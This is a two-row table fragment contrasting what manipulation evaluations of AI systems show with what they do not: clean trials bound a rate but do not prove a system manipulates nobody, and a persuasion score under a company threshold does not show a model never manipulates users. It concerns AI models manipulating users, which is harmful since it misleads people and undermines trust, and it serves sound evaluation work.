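| No manipulation in many independent trials with representative users | The rate among such users is probably below a stated limit | The system manipulates nobody |
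| A persuasion score below a company's threshold | The model changed participants' minds less than the company's standard for concern | The model doesn't manipulate its users |
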